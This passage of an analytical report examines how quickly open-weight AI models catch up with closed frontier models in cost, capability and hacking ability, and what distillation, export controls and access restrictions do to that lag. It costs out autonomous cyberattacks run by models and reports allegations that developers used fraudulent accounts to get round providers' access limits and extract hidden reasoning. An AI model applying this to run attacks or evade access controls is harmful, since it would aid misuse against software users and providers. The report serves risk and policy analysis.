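| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | benchmark scores and *k* | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct fits | cheapest models at each level | 10× | 2–400× |
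| Epoch AI's 2026 review | judgement | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, median | cheapest models at each level | 16× | 2–30,000× |
| MIRI, author's own estimate | judgement | 20× | 2–200× |

The two lowest estimates cover only pre-training up to 2023 and don't measure catch-up on present-day tests. The direct fits measure the right quantity, but with the noisiest method. The Rosetta Stone paper's direct fits have a median of 10×, Scher's best line gives 9×, and the Rosetta Stone figure for the best recipes is also 9×. All three results rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still a better basis for a central estimate than the 60× figure, which falls by more than half when one level is left out. Test-focused training and missing post-training compute mostly make the measured fall too steep, so the true rate is more likely to be below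 10× than these results alone suggest.

None of these rates can continue for long at a fixed level of ability. At 60× a year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP six years later, about the scale of the tiny networks in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Even at 10× a year, it would take 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tenth of what AlphaFold took. Scher's longest line covers less than two and a half years, so no direct evidence supports a forecast much longer than that.

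## How fast the cost of running a fixed ability falls

The cost of reaching a fixed test score with the cheapest available model has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Estimates based only on the price per token go as high as 900 a year, while a price index for the whole market gives less than 2. A model small enough to run on a single gaming card has usually matched a closed model's record on a benchmark within about a year.

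Running cost is a separate barrier because anyone who downloads a model must still buy or rent chips with enough memory to hold its weights. A developer can spread the one-off cost of training over all its users, but as Epoch AI notes, running costs recur with every use. They add up quickly on long autonomous tasks. One of AISI's 100-million-token network attacks would take 28 hours on a machine that handles 1,000 tokens a second, and almost 12 days on one that handles 100.

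### Models that fit on a gaming card

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI studied how long frontier performance takes to reach consumer hardware. They compared the best models of any size with the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card. At the time, that card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up 20 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common.

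Somala and Emberson found that the small models they studied matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of their study. They used GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test), the Intelligence Index and LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Their chart shows a seven-month lag for the RTX 5090 generation. They warn that the lag on real work may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

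Epoch AI had published no update by the end of October 2026, so nobody has shown that the lag is still under a year. One reason to doubt that it is comes from long tasks, because the graphics card has to hold both the model's weights and the text it is working on, which grows with the task. None of the four benchmarks requires tens of millions of tokens of work on one problem.

### The densing law

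Frontier performance reaches small machines because developers keep getting more out of each parameter. A group at Tsinghua University measured this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) and defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

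The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date, ln *ρ* = *At* + *B*. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that they used 29 open base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 12 a year. A model with 40 billion parameters could match one with 400 billion after 11 months, close to the upper end of the measured lag for gaming cards. Matching a model with a trillion parameters would take about 15 months, or less if the larger model used its parameters inefficiently.

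The group acknowledges that density is a relative measure, because nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability. Density also depends on widely used benchmarks, so training a model on those benchmarks would raise its density. It counts parameters rather than running costs, and the two can move in opposite directions, as they did for the two Qwen models in the previous section.

Factual knowledge is a clear exception to the trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions, then used a regression to predict accuracy from release date and the logarithm of model size. For a given release date, models with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher on average. If knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy at a fixed model size should also have risen by about 15 points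 a year. The measured rise was a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Small models have become much better at reasoning without storing more facts. An ability that depends mainly on reasoning could quickly become possible on a gaming graphics card, while one that depends on recalling obscure details would still need a large model. That need is only a limited safeguard, because a small model with a search tool or a folder of documents can look up many of the facts it lacks.

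### Hardware for the largest open-weight models

The leading open-weight models are far too big for one gaming card. Moonshot's Kimi K2, the basis of its releases in early 2026, has about a trillion parameters. At 40 billion per card, it would fill 25 cards, which would cost up to $62,500, not counting the machines to house them. A user would more likely rent a server with data-centre chips, which exchange data much faster than gaming cards do.

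By this rough estimate, a private copy of a leading model costs tens of thousands of dollars to set up. A company or an organised criminal group could afford that, but most individuals would have to either rent or use a smaller model.

Many large open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process each token. This makes them cheaper to run than their size suggests. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion for each token. The computation per token depends on the smaller number, but the memory must hold all 30 billion. The design therefore lowers the price per token much more than the cost of owning the hardware.

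### Price per token and cost per task

Most people pay for models by the token, and the token price of a fixed ability has fallen at very different rates depending on the ability. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks and fitted a line to the logarithm of that price. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 per year.

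The fastest price declines are measured over short periods and with few models. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell at a rate of almost 900 times a year, one of the fastest declines. That rate is based on four models over seven months, from GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens to Phi-4 at $0.12. Without Phi-4, the rate calculated from the other three models is about 30 times a year. There is little reason to expect the 900-fold rate to last a whole year.

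Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they use so many tokens that the price per token is misleading. In the invented figures below, the price per token falls tenfold but the tokens per task rise fivefold, so the cost per task only halves.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens used per task | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $0.10 |

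If a newer model's tokens are ten times cheaper but it uses five times as many of them, the cost of the task only halves. If it used twenty times as many, the task would cost twice as much.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast cost fell at a constant score. On GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Their result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it was based on only 19 models.

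The team also tried to separate the effect of better methods from those of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The team divided the price trend for open-weight models alone by the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3 times a year from better methods. That is similar to the older estimates for training compute, which measure something different. The figure also depends on hosts' margins staying roughly constant, which the team could not check because it could observe only prices.

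Gundlach and colleagues found that running costs are rising at the frontier. The cost of running the best models on a benchmark grew by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. A new ability can therefore be expensive at first, even as older ones become cheap.

### Why the price studies disagree

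How long ago an ability was first reached explains much of the variation in how fast its cost falls. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, a 13-fold drop each year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of matching a record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years, equivalent to 75-fold and 5-fold drops a year.

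Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, cost fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 among those with the lowest. Emberson and Roodman suggest that developers can charge more for a new ability while few of them have it, and that competition and better engineering then bring the price down. If they are right, some of the early fall in price comes from lower profits, and the computation needed has fallen less than the price. The pattern was pronounced on only three of their five benchmarks.

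*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes a 13-fold yearly fall in cost over the past five years. That figure is based on a shorter record than some summaries suggest. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the costs before 2023 were extrapolated from the later trend and outside research.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate. Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a price index for the whole market from 21,024 listed prices and an ability score for each model. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the ability scores gave factors of 1.4 to 2.4. Existing models hardly changed in price, so the whole decline came from new models that offered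 more ability at similar prices.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | a token from the cheapest model at a fixed score, without reasoning models | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | 9–900×, median 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a whole benchmark run at a fixed score | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5–10× |
| Roodman | the cheapest way to reach a fixed score | since 2023 | 13× |
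| Zhu | a token at constant ability, across the market | Jan 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7× |

Zhu's low figure depends more on the period studied than on the inclusion of expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed ability, the price still fell by a factor of just 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level of ability. The index fell in a few steps during 2025, when models such as R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market, and did not fall from January to July 2026. The choice of models also affects the result. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the price fell by a factor of 7 in a year, or 22 when Zhu gave more weight to the models people used most.

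Contaminated benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's ability scale showed signs, though not proof, that newer models had trained on the questions. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models but reduced the estimated price decline, by more than half in some versions of the analysis. Studies that track a single benchmark score are at least as exposed to contamination, so their estimated rates of decline are more likely to be too high than too low.

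Zhu's data can't show whether the cost per completed task is rising or falling. Three versions of the index, each covering a different period, gave yearly changes in the logarithm of cost of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, all compatible with no change. The main reason is that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version, in August 2026. The new figures cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's record-low costs, so they don't contradict his figures.

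The lowest cost of completing a task matters more to the spread of dangerous abilities than the average market price. The most relevant estimate is therefore that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. The lower half of that range is more plausible because training models to do well on tests can make the decline look faster than it is.

### What an autonomous cyberattack costs to run

AISI's July 2026 study, which found open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, also recorded costs. The table compares each open-weight model with an older closed model of similar ability on the narrow tasks. The costs per solved task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are a poor guide to costs on the hardest tasks.

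| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-million-token network attack | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| 100-million-token network attack | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Solved narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Solved narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

These figures all use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and warns that real computing costs may vary. Private hardware would probably cost more per token, because a commercial host keeps its chips busy with requests from many customers, while a private machine may serve only one. An attacker who uses DeepSeek's own service gets the low price, but the company could notice the misuse, and avoiding that risk means paying to run a private copy.

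A model that is cheap per run can also be expensive per success if it usually fails. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten runs, so if it cost as much per run as GLM-5.2 ($46), each completed attack would cost $460. The best closed model succeeded in seven, so at $85 a run each success would cost about $121, just over a quarter as much.

Even so, these sums are small compared with what an expert would charge for the 20 hours the network attack would take. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, frontier models complete tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. It attributes the rise in cost per task to models taking on longer tasks, and finds that the models' cost relative to human labour has not increased.

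Attacks on real software cost more than AISI's exercises. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could easily pay that to attack one valuable target. A thousand exploits would cost about $1 million, or $100,000 if costs fell tenfold.

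## Why followers catch up, and what could change the lag

Open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier despite having much less computing power than the companies they follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, combined. The lag measured so far is a good guide to future lags only as long as whatever makes up for this shortage keeps working.

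A follower can catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the output of the leader's models. It could pass the leader only through its own inventions, and Epoch AI doubts that followers invent faster. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can outbid others for researchers. Google developed the transformer and OpenAI developed reasoning training, and both companies have plenty of compute. Followers probably make more of their progress by using the leaders' methods and models than by inventing their own.

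### The distillation allegations of 2026

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Originally, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output. Commercial APIs do not reveal those probabilities, so outsiders train on the text alone. Distillation is common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds it throughout the post-training of the year's frontier models, and leading companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is disputed when developers distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

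Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security. After Kratsios's July accusation about Fable and Kimi K3, researchers pointed out that nobody had published evidence for it, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

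On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, covered by Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The company said a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning had involved more than 15,000 users since July, and it linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In October, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on output from GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded V4.1-Flash. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, no independently published server logs, account records or training data confirm the report.

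Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also threatened countermeasures, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times. But in a July meeting, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

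The ministry is right that distillation is common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts that when a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly". Nvidia's Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. But the ministry's point doesn't address the narrower complaint that some developers used false identities and tricked models into revealing reasoning their makers had meant to hide.

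### How much distillation contributes

No published study isolates the effect of distillation on the lag. To measure it, someone would have to train the same large model with and without a teacher model's answers, and the developers who could do this have little reason to publish the result. The available evidence covers how much text followers collected and how much distillation helps smaller models.

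Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, estimated the volume of text behind Anthropic's allegations. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies his assumption to each developer.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
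| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |

Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data. Moonshot and MiniMax therefore collected enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, while Lambert expected DeepSeek's data to have a negligible effect on V4. These amounts cover only the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and the companies may have collected more from other providers.

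The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
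| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA. A follower that mostly reports results on tests like MATH will therefore seem to have copied nearly all of the original model's ability.

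Broader evidence also suggests that distillation reduces training compute severalfold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only one of the improvements its developers made. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

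Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters less than it used to. Developers train on another model's answers mainly at the start of post-training, to give the new model a first grasp of a subject. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. These attempts must come from the model being trained, so a follower can't collect them from a rival. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, because its answers can be hard to fit into another developer's training.

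Timing is also evidence against the claim that K3's performance came mainly from Fable. According to scaling01, Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to collect answers, train on them and finish the model. Earlier Claude models could have contributed, and Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges date from before February. Most likely, distillation gave K3 a better start in some subjects, and Moonshot's own training produced most of the final performance.

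If so, blocking distillation would slow followers but not stop them. Anthropic claims that new safeguards cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. But the followers reportedly switched to OpenAI's models, so their later results cannot show what happens to a developer without any strong teacher. Strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers too, and no company can withdraw them. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, by an investor in the industry, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have data from their own products.

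### Copied methods

A follower saves research costs when it learns what worked for the leader. Sometimes it is enough to know that a result is possible. A team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, while little more than the outline of its design was public. Their model, RoseTTAFold, trained for four weeks on 64 chips, using roughly half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

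Reasoning models spread the same way. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1, but several developers had their own versions within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

Epoch AI supposes that a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would still need about three months to train one like it. R1 arrived 4.3 months after o1-preview, which would leave little more than a month to work out the method. This suggests that a follower can't cut its lag behind a new method much below three months unless it has already begun similar work. Followers also need experiments to find out what works for them. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

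Chinese developers publish many of their methods, which helps other followers. AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* describes DeepSeek's work as shared infrastructure for its domestic competitors. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to post-training in 2025. The newest approach, training several specialist models and merging them into one, also appeared in an open-weight model, MiMo Flash V2. Leading labs can read the same papers, so publication helps followers catch up with each other more reliably than it helps them catch up with the frontier.

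Staff who change companies also take methods with them, which probably helps the leaders at least as much as it helps Chinese followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

### More post-training on the same base model

GLM-5.3 shows how far a follower can get without a new base model. Z.ai made it from GLM-5.2's base by post-training alone. Lambert's commentary *GLM-5.3* puts the model at about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of K3's 2.8 trillion, yet it passed K3 on many benchmarks two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed this to more training environments, more varied tasks and more compute used on them. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a software project with automatic tests, where a model can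 practise and be scored.

A developer that already has a good base model can therefore make its next advance by paying only for more post-training. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so other developers could start from the same base without paying for its pre-training. They would still need the training environments, the skill to combine them and enough chips to run millions of attempts. Z.ai has not published its post-training compute, so outsiders cannot tell what this route costs. It may have saved Z.ai mainly time rather than compute.

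The supply of environments is growing. Lambert hears that American data companies sell them to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same ones that American developers use. He is very uncertain about the size of this trade, but if it is as large as he suspects, followers can buy some of what they would otherwise have to invent or distil.

There are limits to what one base model can learn. GLM-5.3 handles only text, and Lambert thinks its abilities are probably narrower than those of Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. Focusing on a few valuable kinds of work makes post-training easier. This narrowness is less reassuring when it comes to dangerous abilities, because hacking was one of the areas where GLM-5.3 improved most. Post-training can evidently bring a follower close to the frontier in one field while leaving it well behind in others.

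Lambert gives the most weight to release schedules. He thinks Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and Chinese developers use those months to keep improving. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They put the delay for Fable at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. If leaders delay releases further for safety testing, the measured lag will shrink even when followers are no faster.

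### Chips and export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit how much compute Chinese developers can use. The developers' exact supply is unknown. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between the largest American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, but it has no good data on total budgets. Moonshot evidently had enough compute for K3, the largest open-weight model so far. The Decoder reports that Kratsios alleged the company had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips.

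Domestic chips help most with running finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had worked closely with Huawei so that V4 would run on Huawei's Ascend processors. China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* reports that DeepSeek has told users that future prices for V4 Pro depend on how fast Huawei can make the chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Stack* concludes that export controls slow the training of frontier models but not the use of existing ones.

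That distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes into having the model generate attempts. A chip that can run a model can do this part of the training. Export controls may therefore hold back new base models more than they hold back further post-training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3. Access to American models also partly substitutes for chips, because a developer with money but no chips can pay a provider to generate its training data. Lambert expects restrictions on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation, because physical goods are easier to control.

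The first section's formula for the delay between two developers with different budgets gives a rough idea of how much the compute gap could matter. The table applies it using Epoch AI's best guess that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold each year. It covers three cases, in which distillation and copied methods reduce the compute the follower needs by nothing, by a factor of three, or by a factor of five.

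| Leader's compute advantage | No extra saving | Follower saves 3× | Follower saves 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 12 months | 6.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 30× | 17.7 months | 12 months | 9.3 months |

A tenfold advantage and a threefold to fivefold saving give a delay of about four to six months, close to the measured lag. The match is partly luck, because the table counts some of the benefit from distillation twice (the tenfold yearly efficiency gain already includes it) and leaves out growth in the follower's own budget, which would shorten every delay. The differences between rows are more informative than the individual delays. If the leader's advantage tripled, the lag would grow by nearly six months at a tenfold yearly efficiency gain, or by a full year at a threefold gain.

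We can't yet tell from the record how much export controls have contributed to the lag. Chris McGuire, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after V4's release that the American lead was holding and that the controls were working. But we'd also expect a steady lead if the controls had little effect and something else kept followers behind. The United States announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026, and any effect on new models would take months to appear.

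### The decision to publish weights

These causes produce an open-weight model only if a capable developer chooses to publish one, and companies often change their minds about this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1.

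Publishing weights attracts users and attention, which matter most to a company that is behind. High benchmark scores help Z.ai raise money and lift its share price, and it reportedly earns about $1 billion a year, largely from installing models on customers' own machines. Nvidia has a different motive. Lambert explains that it wants many buyers for its chips and would lose if a few large AI companies designed their own. He considers the November resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models.

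The incentive to publish weights weakens as training gets more expensive, because a closed model usually earns more. 4o4-ai's *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* summarises Lambert's argument that fewer organisations will publish near-frontier weights and that a group of companies will eventually have to share the cost. In mid-2026 he forecast that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and that this would affect their models three to nine months later, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. Z.ai's revenue is some evidence against this forecast, but a company with paying customers also has more to gain from keeping its next model closed.

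Safety reviews have so far only delayed the release of weights, as when Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's. Government restrictions could have a larger effect. Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that in July 2026 the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. American companies resisted such limits. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) describes investors and entrepreneurs who feared depending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compared open weights with the open-source software that runs most of the internet.

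An American ban on open-weight models would have less effect on the lag than on American businesses. It could stop companies from using Kimi or GLM legally, and it could stop American developers from publishing weights, but Moonshot and Z.ai could still publish theirs. A rule against downloading them would not deter someone planning a crime. The ban would lengthen the lag only if losing American customers left Chinese developers with too little money to keep up.

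Chinese policy matters more because the best open-weight models come from China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to build artificial general intelligence. Freely available weights suit that aim because factories and ministries can adapt them cheaply. But if the Chinese government came to see its best models as a military asset or a danger at home, it might stop their release, and the open-weight lag would grow.

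### The case for a growing lag

American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips, while Chinese companies face export controls and a shortage of domestic chips. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap between the two countries will narrow much in the next two to three years. Tang Jie of the Chinese company Z.ai has suggested that it may be widening. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI, using its own tests, found that the gap between open models and the American frontier has widened over time.

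Leaders can also restrict access to the models that followers want to copy. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, so competitors had little chance to learn from its answers. Leading companies also use their AI systems to help develop new ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects it to grow within a few years. A leader with better models and more chips to run them would gain the most, so its lead could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

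The most specific forecast is scaling01's estimate of when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general ability. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted results from Anthropic's index to get 161. The table shows when different trend lines reach that score.

| Trend | Date of match | Lag behind Mythos Preview | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | March 2027 | 11 months | 8.7–14.4 months |
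| Moonshot alone | December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1–10.6 months |
| Z.ai alone | December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6–12.5 months |

All three central forecasts are well above K3's lag of four to five months at its release. They may be too long, because scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 and Epoch AI later gave it 157.3. If Moonshot's models improved from the later score at their usual rate, they would reach 161 in late October 2026, about six and a half months after Mythos Preview. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which has a range of 158 to 166. If the true score were 166, Moonshot would need about four more months.

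### The case for a stable or shrinking lag

Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models have caught up to the frontier faster with each new kind of model. They use different benchmarks for each of three eras: early chatbots, reasoning models, and agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, about half as long as they took to match the first model of the chatbot era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

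The halving pattern has only three points, and each depends on which model the researchers chose to start from. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests. That is faster than 8.5 months, but not twice as fast. K3 beat Fable 5 on the researchers' combined score, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. The pattern is reasonable evidence that followers now copy a new kind of model faster, but weak evidence that the time will halve again.

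The evidence better supports a stable lag. On the ECI, Chinese models have stayed a similar distance behind while the gap in training compute grew. scaling01 puts Moonshot's improvement at 13.8 points a year, Z.ai's at 16.2 and OpenAI's at 14.3. At those rates, the lag behind OpenAI would stay about the same or shrink slowly. Anthropic's rate is higher, at 18.1 points a year without Mythos Preview and 25 with it. If Anthropic sustains either rate and releases its models, the lag will grow even if Chinese developers keep improving as fast as they do now.

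The lag for a single ability can be much shorter than these forecasts. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's rate of complete exploits about four months after Mythos appeared, which is half the lag that scaling01 forecast for general ability. Followers may continue to catch up in about four months on tasks where success is as easy to check as it is for an exploit, even if the general lag grows towards a year.

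## How much time an access restriction buys

An access restriction is any rule or company decision that limits who may use a model or obtain its weights. It delays the spread of an ability but cannot stop it. The best test so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and kept from the public because of its skill at hacking. Four to five months later, an open-weight model matched it at building complete exploits. On a broader measure of hacking ability, the best open-weight model was still behind in late October, more than six months after the announcement.

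The delay from an access restriction begins when a closed model gains a dangerous ability and ends when an open-weight model has it too. Until then, the restriction protects against people, including most criminals, who can neither train such a model nor get approval to use one. It does not protect against a government or company that can train an equivalent, and it fails early if someone steals the weights.

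Defenders can use the delay only while they have access to the model. If Anthropic finished the underlying model in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, it had more than six months before the weights of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight rival, came out around the end of August. Its partners had less than five months. Everyone else had no access to the model and depended on fixes from the partners' work.

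### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It therefore offered the model to organisations that could repair widely used software, through Project Glasswing. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos #2* that the recipients were large companies that joined at the launch and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave them $100 million in free credits and promised to report on progress after 90 days.

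Companies with access disclosed more flaws. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, carries a summary of a study of 13 such companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The study compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per company each month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese companies, the increase was only about 40%.

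The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because large non-Chinese companies are more similar to the 13 companies. On the same base, it implies about 150 extra flaws a month across all 13, compared with 470 for the larger figure. Anthropic chose who took part, so neither comparison is an experiment. The study also counts only disclosed flaws, so it cannot show how many users installed a fix before attackers had a similar model.

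### Open-weight results against Mythos Preview

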